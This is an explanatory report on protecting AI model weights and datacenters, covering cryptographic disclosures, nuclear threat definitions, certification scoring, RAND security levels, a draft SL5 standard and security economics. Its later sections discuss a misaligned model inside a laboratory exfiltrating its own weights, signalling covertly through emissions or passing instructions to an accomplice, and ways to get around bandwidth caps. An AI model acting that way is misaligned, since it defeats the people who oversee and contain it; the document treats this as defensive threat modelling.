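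The result does not by itself break ciphers, even though finding a cipher's key can be written as a 3-SAT puzzle. It describes what happens as puzzles grow without limit, so it does not bound the time needed for a puzzle of any particular size. The puzzle for a cipher also has far more choices than the key has bits, because it has to represent every intermediate step of the calculation. If, for example, a 128-bit cipher becomes a puzzle with 10,000 choices and the new running time is 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*), solving it takes about 2^753 steps, far more than the 2^128 needed to try every key. RSA never depended on the hypothesis, since the best factoring methods were already faster than exponential.

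The refutation does weaken a common argument for trusting ciphers, which is that many clever people have spent decades looking for an attack and failed. Many clever people had also failed to refute this hypothesis. The argument still has some force, because ciphers and 3-SAT are different problems.

### The December 2026 disclosures

Less than six weeks later, AI companies disclosed weaknesses in cryptography that people use. Several announcements came out in the same week and are easy to confuse.

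On 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards, which are ciphers and signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the company said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one family of lattices. On 2 December, eight technology companies endorsed a faster move to the post-quantum standards in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The statement supports government guidance in general terms and discloses no weakness.

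On 2 December, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their migration, because AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some systems in use. The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made these discoveries separately. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

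Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of the discovery through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security".

Outsiders can only guess which algorithms are weak. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several guesses, none of them confirmed. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main system that protects websites, are affected. Bruce Schneier heard from a source that a widely used elliptic curve was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They often apply the word to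 any attack that takes less work than the designers estimated, even one that nobody could carry out in practice.

The disclosures have changed some migration dates and not others.

| Who is migrating | Earlier plan | After the disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years out | First half of 2027, critical systems sooner |
| US high-value systems | 2030 for exchanging keys, 2031 for signatures | NIST is preparing an earlier timetable for retiring old algorithms |
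| Other US agency systems | 2035 | The same NIST timetable may bring this forward |
| Highest-priority UK systems | End of 2030 | No change |

The two companies know what the weaknesses are, and they moved their own dates the furthest. That is probably better evidence of how serious the matter is than the reassuring public statements, although companies that run AI models also have unusually valuable secrets and can update their software quickly. In terms of Mosca's inequality, they cut *y* from several years to about six months. This limits how much more an eavesdropper can collect but doesn't protect messages already recorded.

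Whitehouse's confidence about criminals depends on such discoveries staying rare. The NSA and IBM kept differential cryptanalysis out of the literature for about 16 years, whereas two companies separately found the new weaknesses while testing their models. They haven't said whether they found the same ones. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the US are also doing research. The US government may nevertheless try to slow the work down. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter, and Soghoian relays a Reuters report that the NSA has already halted the laboratories' cryptography research and wants a "first look" at future findings. Restrictions would give defenders more time only if nobody beyond their reach found the same weaknesses.

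Soghoian expects a hurried migration to cost much more than a planned one and warns that it could take important systems down. The replacement algorithms may also need replacing one day, as the lattice research suggests. The NCSC and the NSA therefore recommend cryptographic agility, building systems so that their owners can swap one algorithm for another. The NSA also advises leaving spare memory and processing power for algorithms that do not exist yet. Both measures help owners prepare for a stronger attacker without predicting what the attacker will discover.

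### What a datacenter can borrow

Unlike the owner of a datacenter, cryptographers can measure security in bits and add more with little extra computation. Ten more bits make a key about a thousand times harder to find by brute force. Nobody can measure a night guard's protection this way, and a second guard costs as much as the first without making a burglary a thousand times harder. Even in cryptography, the number of bits accounts only for attacks the designer knows about, so the owner of a datacenter should be suspicious of any security score presented as similarly precise.

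The second advantage is that cryptographic parts are mostly replaceable. Whitehouse told reporters that about 70 per cent of UK internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, and many users got it through automatic updates without noticing. A datacenter's walls can't be upgraded this way, so its owner will find a wrong choice of protection much harder to correct.

Mosca's inequality still applies to physical protections, but without *x*. A spy can record encrypted messages now and read them in ten years, whereas a thief who can't get into the building today can't steal today's unencrypted weights by becoming more skilled later. The owner is therefore late if the lead time *y* is longer than *z*. If an isolated building takes three years to build and capable attackers will arrive in two, the weights are exposed for a year. If someone has already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights,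 *x* applies again and equals how long the model will still be worth having.

The most useful habit to borrow from cryptography is retiring a defence before anyone has publicly defeated it. NIST began phasing out 1,024-bit keys more than a decade before Weis judged that many organisations could break them. A laboratory could likewise set an expiry date for each important protection at installation, and choose that date on the assumption that the best attackers are some years ahead of the public record.

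## Official attacker definitions in nuclear security and product certification

Cryptographers can describe an attacker by the number of steps it can compute. There is no such unit for armed intruders at a power station, or for the skill and patience needed to break into a payment terminal. Officials in nuclear security and product certification have instead written descriptions of the attackers they assume, and have kept those descriptions in use for decades.

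### The design basis threat

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial nuclear plants and decides how strong an attacker they must be able to defeat. The commission officially calls this attacker the design basis threat. It has been part of federal regulations since 1979, according to the commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*.

The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and know which equipment to target. They may come as one group or several, through one entry point or many, and an employee may be helping them. They have automatic weapons and explosives, and may use vehicle bombs on land or water. The last item on the list is "A cyber attack", which covers both an amateur and a team of state hackers.

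The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps the number of attackers and their exact weapons in confidential documents, which it can update without rewriting the regulation. The commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that set out most of the current text, explains how it chose the number. Its staff studied the size of the groups in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones, and consulted intelligence and police agencies. They considered tactics that potential attackers had used, discussed or trained for, rather than the worst imaginable attack, because "there is no theoretical limit to what attack scenarios can be conceived". This approach works reasonably well for people, who usually have to practise, but it would miss an ability that first appears during the attack.

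Even a well-documented attack doesn't settle how many attackers a plant should prepare for. Nineteen hijackers took part in the attacks of September 2001, and several members of the public argued that plants should prepare for about that many. The commission replied that one official report had counted four separate hijackings, while the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. The first count suggests preparing for groups of about five, and the second suggests preparing for a force of 19. Anyone who writes a similar definition for AI will have to decide whether to count a thousand copies of one model as one attacker or as a thousand.

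### Revisions after attacks

The commission reviews the threat twice a year, but it revised the design basis threat only twice between the late 1970s and 2006, both times after attacks or intrusions. This history comes from *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The first revision added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year. The second, in April 2003, responded to the attacks of September 2001 by raising the number of attackers, expanding their list of weapons and increasing the size of the vehicle bomb.

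Plants had until 29 October 2004 to make the necessary improvements, more than three years after the September 2001 attacks. The industry's trade association estimated that all security improvements since the attacks had cost over $1.2 billion, or about $18 million per site. By November 2005, the commission had staged mock attacks at only 20 of the 65 sites.

A three-year delay may be tolerable if new attackers resemble earlier ones. An AI laboratory with the same delay would now be finishing its defences against models from late 2023.

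### Aircraft and enemies of the state

The 2007 rule wrote the 2003 changes into the general regulations and added cyber attacks. It left out attacks from the air, although about 820 of the 919 public comments asked for protection against them. Many wanted a "beamhenge", a lattice of steel beams and cables standing some distance from the reactor to shield it from an airliner.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered that stopping an aircraft attack takes military weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, so such an attack is beyond what "a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against". It left defense against aircraft to the armed forces and aviation security agencies, and required plants to prepare to limit the damage from large fires and explosions. Its engineering studies of a few plants had found that an aircraft strike was unlikely to both damage the reactor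 core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. In 2009 the commission also required plants to have procedures for specific aircraft threats, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) notes.

A private company can put up steel beams, so the argument about missiles doesn't rule out a beamhenge. The commission rejected the barrier because it judged the measures for limiting damage to be enough. Datacenter owners also face the questions of which defenses a private company can provide and whether limiting damage is enough. Amazon could not have shot down the drones that hit its buildings in the Gulf, but it could have chosen stronger roofs or sites further apart.

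A second limit on operators' duties is older than the design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1967 regulation *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* exempts plants from providing special protection against an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. Officials at the time worried that Cuba might attack plants in Florida. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts* keeps the exemption in newer licensing rules.

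The enemy rule depends on who the attackers are, whereas the design basis threat depends on what they can do. The commission insisted in 2007 that these are separate ideas, and according to GAO it did not use the enemy rule to excuse plants from defending against al-Qaeda. If AI gives criminals abilities that used to belong to states, a rule about identity would leave the owner responsible for stopping them, while a rule about ability would excuse the owner once they became strong enough. Only the rule about identity would excuse the owner if a foreign spy walked in through an unlocked door.

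### Who answers beyond the line

Broadly, the operator pays for protection up to the design basis threat, and the state deals with anything stronger. Several commenters asked the commission to define the exact boundary between these duties, but it refused, calling a fixed boundary "neither possible nor desirable". It expected a plant's guards to keep fighting an attacker stronger than the design basis threat, though less and less effectively, while police and federal forces came to help.

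But the commission has no authority to send soldiers to a plant, so taking a threat off the operator's list doesn't guarantee that anyone else will defend against it. An AI laboratory that leaves defense against foreign intelligence agencies to the government could likewise find that nobody is providing it.

The state has also begun to take on some of the defense against attackers within the design basis threat. The Code of Federal Regulations now lets some plants rely on police or other outside armed responders to stop these attackers. A plant that does so must delay the attackers long enough for help to arrive, offer the responders training and describe their role in its security plan.

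### Mock attacks

Congress made mock attacks a legal requirement in 2005 (Congressional Research Service, 2006), and each plant now faces them every three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the procedure. Inspectors walk around the site, study its defences and use a model of the site to play out attacks. Serving members of the US special forces then help the inspectors design attacks aimed at the weaknesses they have found. A mock attack force with simulated weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. A second team of guards opposes the mock attackers while the regular team continues to protect the plant.

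In 2025 the commission held 33 exercises and judged 30 of them effective. In one marginal case, the attackers "destroyed" some but not all of the equipment they needed to destroy. In the other two, the guards did not carry out their protective strategy effectively. There were eight such failures from 2018 to 2025, never more than two in a year, and the commission rated the resulting findings as having very low security significance.

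Two failures in 33 is about 6 per cent, but a real attack could have a higher or lower chance of success. The people who plan the mock attack have toured the site and studied its defences, which makes the exercise harder for the guards than a real attack, but the guards also know that an exercise is coming. At one exercise that GAO observed, a lapse in secrecy may have given them advance knowledge of the scenario. The mock attackers have only the abilities in the design basis threat, so the exercises do not test the site against more capable attackers.

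Routine inspections at power plants in 2025 produced 61 security findings, 41 of which concerned cybersecurity. The commission expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as plants gain experience.

After the 2026–2028 cycle, the commission plans to switch to watching a single mock attack that the operator conducts, as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of inspection. This should save money, but it gives the operator more control over a test it must pass.

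### Scoring attacks on certified products

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. It is the basis of the European Union's first cybersecurity certification scheme (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026). Evaluators look for ways to break a product and give each one an "attack potential" score based on what an attacker would need to carry it out. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out the scoring rules.

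| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, insufficient: attack impossible |
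| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made kinds 9 |

The successful attack with the lowest total decides which of five levels of vulnerability testing the product can pass.

| Lowest total | Attacker needed | Highest level passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | 5 |

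In a hypothetical example, the easiest way to break a payment terminal takes about two months (7 points) and an expert (6), with public knowledge (0), easy access (1) and standard equipment (0). The total is 14, so a successful attack requires a moderate attacker and the terminal passes level 3. If an AI system let someone with no expertise do the same thing in a day, the time and expertise scores would fall to 0, the total would fall to 1, and the terminal would fail at every level. Its certificate would then mean less, even though the product had not changed. The methodology's example of a score of 1 is a short numerical passcode that a layman could guess in about 42 hours.

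The terminal would lose its certificate even with much smaller improvements. If AI only cut the time from two months to one, the total would be 11, too low for level 3. Evaluators might count the AI system as specialised equipment and add 4 points, but that would only raise the final score from 1 to 5. Under the existing methodology, one factor can replace another, and freely shared tools can make up for an attacker's lack of expertise.

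Products that also rely on the other three factors keep more of their rating. For example, the easiest attack on a second device might take the same time and expertise but also need sensitive design information (7), dozens of sample devices (4) and specialised equipment (4). That device would score 28 and pass level 5. If AI cut the time to a week and removed the need for an expert, the device would still score 16 and pass level 3. Some of the remaining points may also be lost, since an AI system might work out the design information by studying the device.

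An attack that is too slow to succeed can become possible if the attacker gets faster. The methodology gives the example of a key that the owner changes every week and an attack that takes two weeks. Evaluators treat this attack as impossible, whatever its other scores. If AI cut the attack to three days, the attacker could finish before the key changed.

Certification bodies know that their evidence goes out of date. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) tells evaluators to repeat their search for publicly known flaws if 30 days or more pass before they complete the final report. The repeated search catches flaws published during the evaluation, but not later improvements in attackers' skill. The scoring can also change. In February 2025 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, issued a second version of its guidance for one class of hardware, *Application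 of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025).

### Whether a written line is worth having

Critics argue that the design basis threat defines the attacker to fit the budget. When the commission's threat specialists circulated their draft before the 2003 revision, the industry objected that some weapons were too expensive to defend against, or belonged to enemies of the state. The specialists then dropped certain weapons, and the commissioners removed two more that the specialists thought attackers could plausibly use. Officials told GAO that the specialists based their changes on further study of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. GAO concluded that the process still made it look as though the industry's view of what was feasible had shaped the result. It also found that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what a private force can reasonably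 resist.

In the 2007 rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied that cost determines which attackers nuclear facilities must defend against, and pointed out that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate. But it added that the confidential guidance, which lists the specific weapons, may consider the cost of different ways to meet a requirement. It also argued that detailed criteria would unnecessarily limit its judgement.

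POGO's *GAO Report* gives a reason to doubt that the threat alone determines how many attackers a site must prepare for. POGO, a watchdog group, compared two privately run sites that make fuel for the US Navy's reactors with nuclear weapons sites run by the Department of Energy. Both kinds of site held the same highly enriched uranium, which would presumably be equally attractive to a thief at either, yet the private ones had to prepare for only about half as many attackers.

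Common Criteria allows a similar choice. The author of a product's security specification, often its manufacturer, chooses the level of attacker, and the Swedish body notes that evaluators are not expected to test beyond that level. The methodology also states that its point values are "not mathematically proven".

The reply to these criticisms is that people can test and audit a written attacker definition. GAO's auditors had both the specialists' recommendations and the final list, so they could show that weapons had been removed. The public can't check the number of attackers because it is secret, but auditors with security clearance can. AI companies' attacker definitions could be audited in the same way, and RAND's five security levels offer one existing set.

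A written assumption about time or skill is also easy to recheck. A laboratory that records "an expert would need two months to get through this" can repeat the attempt with each new AI model to check whether the estimate still holds.

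## Expert scales for AI laboratories: RAND's five levels and the standards built on them

No regulator has written a design basis threat for AI laboratories. The nearest equivalent is the scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which ranks attackers in five classes and sets a level of protection against each. Companies don't have to follow it, but most later proposals use its terms.

### Five classes of attacker

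RAND calls its attacker classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. The table gives their definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in their study of algorithmic know-how. The table's figures are rough upper limits for one operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited skill | Days | $1,000 | None |
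| OC2 | Professionals after easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
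| OC5 | Top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built up over decades |

The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. A defence that barely holds against OC4 may therefore be far too weak for OC5.

The names in the second column are only examples. RAND classifies an operation by its resources and abilities, regardless of who runs it, so the scale resembles the design basis threat more than the rule about enemies of the state. One country can appear in two classes, since the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Whether a laboratory faces an OC5 operation therefore depends on how badly such a state wants its models.

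### How experts scored the attacks

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials, senior staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 methods of attack, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. They included a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

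The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score is the chance that one operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with basic security, so it understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. The researchers circulated draft scores, collected corrections and held workshops. They describe the result as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods and concentrated on scores they thought were wrong, so an unchallenged score may reflect either agreement or inattention.

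The scores also help determine which protections belong at each level. Protection against a method starts at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. Eight of the 38 methods score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals and insiders has no reason to guard against them. If AI brought one of the eight within a criminal group's reach, protection against it would have to start at a lower level. The published scores can't show whether this has happened, because they describe what was feasible in 2024.

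The scores deserve more weight for less capable attackers than for states. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and about OC1 to OC3, because they had many cases to learn from. They disagreed much more about states. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation, so a compromise score matches neither group's view.

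Public evidence can't settle the disagreement. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND therefore thinks its assessments are more likely to underestimate the threat than exaggerate it. It also warns against judging an attack by what it would cost to develop from scratch, since states reuse their tools across many operations.

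Expert judgement of this kind can show which attacks informed people take seriously and roughly which attackers could carry them out, but not how likely a particular laboratory is to withstand an OC5 operation.

### Five levels of protection

Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number, and each includes the measures of the levels below. SL1 consists of basic good practice, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. SL2 requires storing weights on servers rather than laptops, and testing by outsiders. SL3 adds protection against insiders by reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and restricting what they can do with them. SL4 moves critical protections from software into hardware and limits how fast data can leave. SL5 cuts the weights off from outside networks, except where the company needs a connection to serve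 customers.

RAND defines a system at each of the first four levels as one that can "likely" stop that level's attackers. It defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to" stop most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

The number of independent layers of protection rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Extra layers add little if they share a weakness, so an owner who pays for the four added at SL5 needs to know that they don't depend on the same administrator, supplier or chip.

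RAND presents the levels as benchmarks, not as a complete standard. Even if a company has put every SL4 measure in place, only an attack or a very good test could show whether those measures are sufficient. Strength in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another. A laboratory with SL5 networks but SL2 background checks would still be an easy target for bribery.

### Know-how and datacenters

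RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic know-how with the help of 20 experts. They list 44 methods of attack, six of them new, including drawing secrets out of researchers in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts judged whether each method was feasible, and the team converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack was possible, not that it was likely to succeed.

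The main defence is to divide know-how into compartments. At the second of the five insight security levels, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third level makes the compartments formal, and the fourth separates them with encryption, so that a spy who gets hired can reach only one. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to live on site. These divisions seriously hinder AI research, which often depends on combining ideas from different areas. AI tools with broad access, such as coding assistants, can also undo the separation by revealing one team's secrets to another.

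A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how. This may be sensible because a thief can run stolen weights almost at once but needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to exploit a stolen training method.

Datacenters need their own protection. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on consultations with 21 specialists in cyber and hardware security. It identifies three neglected dangers: secrets leaking through a machine's electrical and electromagnetic emissions, tampering with equipment before installation, and the covert transfer of model weights out of the building. It recommends a new standard that starts with current best practice and later rises to a level that can withstand attacks by states.

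*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that existing standards fit AI datacenters poorly. They concentrate on traffic into and out of a building, which security staff can inspect at the boundary. During training, most traffic runs between chips inside the building, in volumes too large for ordinary monitoring and over connections with no inspection points. Long training runs also save regular checkpoints so that engineers can recover from a crash. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, but the usual standards don't treat it as one. The foundation recommends adapting the US government's general catalogue of security controls rather than writing new standards from scratch.

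NIST has started writing official guidance. Its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), published in July, examines the computers, storage and networks, and leaves buildings, power, staff and supply chains to other work. It counts AI agents as insiders because of their autonomy, and suggests that some high-security sites could limit how fast data enters and leaves. The draft doesn't define classes of attacker, so an owner can use it to find protections worth considering but not to decide when there are enough of them.

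### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into something companies can build. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes an OC5 attacker, which has the equivalent of about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. The standard mainly covers a laboratory that is close to automating its own research and whose best models may be more valuable to it for doing research than as products.

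This focus makes it easier to defend against capable states. RAND assumed that companies must keep their models available online, and thought off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The task force's design has no connection to outside networks, because it covers training, research and internal use. But a company that also sells access to the same model needs another copy on connected machines, and a thief needs only the less secure copy. The design is therefore most useful for unreleased models.

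The isolated network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller networks for the machines that use the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature. Researchers can't write and run code there interactively. AI models can still design experiments, but the experiments run in confined environments outside the enclave.

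The AI chips in an enclave must protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Each chip must decrypt data internally, control access to its own memory, and encrypt results before the host computer can read them. It must also refuse unsigned code and resist physical tampering. Current chips don't do all this. The memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, relies on the host's main processor, and commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. An attacker may also combine several permitted operations to leak data. Chipmakers have to design these protections in before production, so a laboratory must ask for them years ahead.

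The rules for staff are just as demanding. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter protected areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Critical operations on the weights also need two people's approval. The background checks imitate government vetting, but a private company can't see government records, and the task force doubts that private checks suffice against states. In June 2026 a US presidential memorandum listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways agencies could help AI companies (*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Just Security). But official clearances may not be the answer, since *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the head of the task force, called the US clearance process too slow for an industry with so many foreign engineers.

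This first draft covers only protections with long lead times, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. The aim is that a laboratory could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, at some point before 2028 or 2029. If OC5 attackers will target a laboratory in 18 months, for example, it can wait another year before deciding if it has already prepared, but if it still has to build these protections, it won't finish in time.

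The plan works only if the laboratory knows six months ahead that it will need the protection. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, so a laboratory that waited for evidence of an attack would act too late. The abilities of its own models are a more practical trigger, because staff can test them. The draft leaves each organisation to decide which abilities make a model worth protecting at SL5.

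The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's own web page, predicts that on the current path SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 datacenters in coordination with frontier laboratories.

The draft requires laboratories to screen all incoming data for material that could corrupt a model, but the task force concedes that the best available methods don't work well enough against sophisticated attackers. It is also unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state. As a precaution, it calls for two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one product is not enough to expose the link. But if both devices use the same algorithm, a mathematical weakness of the kind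 AI companies disclosed in December 2026 could defeat both.

### A limit on how fast data can leave

The most distinctive protection in the draft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, but the answers people need from it are mostly short, so a connection can be slow enough to keep the weights from getting out and still carry the answers.

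The draft gives no figure for the limit, so suppose a model fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and compare two caps.

| Outbound cap | Calculation | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 8 trillion ÷ 100 million = 80,000 seconds | 22 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 8 trillion ÷ 100,000 = 80 million seconds | 926 days |

At the faster cap, a thief could steal the model in about a day. At the slower one, the theft would take two and a half years even if the thief used the whole connection and nobody noticed, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

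An attacker can get past a software rule that blocks weights from leaving by disguising the weights as other data or by taking over the program that enforces the rule. A hardware cap on transfer speed slows all data equally, so the transfer would still take 926 days however well the attacker disguised the weights.

A clever attacker can still do a little better. Storing each number in the model at a quarter of its original precision would cut the time to about 231 days, but would make the stolen model somewhat worse. If ten enclaves held the same model, an attacker inside all of them could take a tenth from each in 93 days. The owner can allow for these tricks by setting a lower cap, just as a cryptographer uses a longer key to allow for better attacks.

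A lower cap also restricts legitimate work. At 100 kilobits per second, an enclave can send out roughly 2,000 words of plain text a second, which is plenty for a few hundred human readers but not for a public service or a large population of AI agents. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the cap. Some thought it extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to normal use. They may have had different uses in mind, since the cap suits internal research much better than a service for millions of customers. The task force suggests saving capacity by deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer, or by sending out only a plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside would then carry out.

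The cap makes it hard to train one model across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links datacenters with dedicated fibre so they can train a model together. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so large transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. The task force tentatively suggests exchanging disks once a day, but it doesn't know whether training would work that way.

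Someone could also get around the cap by stealing one of those disks. The thief would still need its encryption key, but a 256-bit key could leave through the slower connection in less than three milliseconds. The draft therefore requires the chips to keep their keys in protected hardware. The cap also offers little protection for know-how, because a valuable idea may fit in a few lines of code. It doesn't prevent sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out of the building.

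### Whether AI moves attackers up the scale or off it

RAND's classes of attacker describe human organisations, and the highest class covers the strongest states. One view is that AI moves attackers up this scale without making it obsolete. In the proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 RAND report's lead author, expects AI to empower attackers with fewer resources. RAND's definitions can accommodate this because they cover any operation "comparable to" a given number of people. For example, an OC3 group of ten working for six months does five person-years of work, while an OC4 operation uses 100. If AI made the group 20 times as productive, it could do as much work as an OC4 operation, and the laboratory would need SL4 protection against it.

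AI can give a criminal group more labour, but not a state's legal cover, decades of accumulated access or officers who can enter a building. A group might match OC5 at finding zero-days and remain at OC3 for bribery and break-ins. RAND's scale has no class for such a group, because a single number has to cover every method and each class by definition has all the abilities of the classes below it. The table of 38 methods is more useful here than the five classes, because an owner could rescore the methods with each new generation of AI models and strengthen only the defences that the new scores affect.

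The argument that AI could create attackers outside RAND's scale is strongest for a misaligned model inside the laboratory. RAND's typical insider has valuable access but much less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate, while its OC5 attacker has the expertise but must work to gain access. A model could have both from the start, because the laboratory gives it access in order to use it. Adding an OC6 for attackers with larger budgets would not fix this, because the problem is that the model combines expertise with authorized access.

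The SL5 draft has no measures specific to this threat yet, but some of its protections would help. The bandwidth cap would slow a model trying to copy itself out. The draft also argues for shielded equipment racks, partly because an advanced model could send covert signals through electromagnetic emissions. Thiergart argued, however, that no design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, and that strong containment can only give people time to find better solutions.

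The first view is more convincing for outside attackers, because they still need to get in, and states keep advantages that software can't replace. A security level gives the owner little guidance about models already inside. It would be more useful to know what each model can reach and how much harm it could do before anyone stopped it. The bandwidth cap limits only some of that harm. At 100 kilobits per second, a model would need years to send out its own weights, but only about a quarter of a second to send a page of instructions to an accomplice.

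## Economic models: how much protection is worth buying

RAND's levels match protections to attackers, but an owner also has to decide whether stopping a given attacker is worth the price. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) calculated how much a firm should spend on security to minimize the sum of that spending and its expected losses. Researchers have been testing and extending their model since.

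### Spending until a dollar saves a dollar

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the model, gives the example of a firm with data worth $100 million and a 20 per cent chance of a breach. The expected loss is $20 million. The first $1 million of protection halves it to $10 million, the second brings it down to $6.7 million, the third to $5 million and the fourth to $4 million. The fourth million saves exactly what it costs, and a fifth would save only about $670,000, so the firm should spend $4 million.

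In the general model, *v* is the probability of a breach with no extra protection, *L* is the loss if a breach happens, and *z* is the amount the firm spends. Gordon and Loeb tried two formulas for *S*, the probability of a breach that remains after the spending. The first is

*S* = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*

where a higher *α* or *β* means that each dollar buys more protection. The firm wants to minimise *SL* + *z*, its remaining expected loss plus its spending. The next dollar reduces the expected loss by *vβαL* / (*αz* + 1)^(*β* + 1). Setting that saving equal to one dollar gives the best budget:

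*z* = ((*vβαL*)^(1/(*β* + 1)) − 1) / *α*

If *vβαL* is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, and the firm should spend nothing.

### What a stronger attacker does to the budget

A stronger attacker can make each dollar of protection less effective, which lowers *α*. Suppose a laboratory would lose $1 billion if somebody stole its weights, the chance of theft is 50 per cent without extra protection, and *β* is 1. When *α* is 0.1 per million dollars, spending $10 million halves the risk to 25 per cent. The same reduction takes $100 million if a stronger attacker makes protection a tenth as effective, and $1 billion if it becomes a hundredth as effective.

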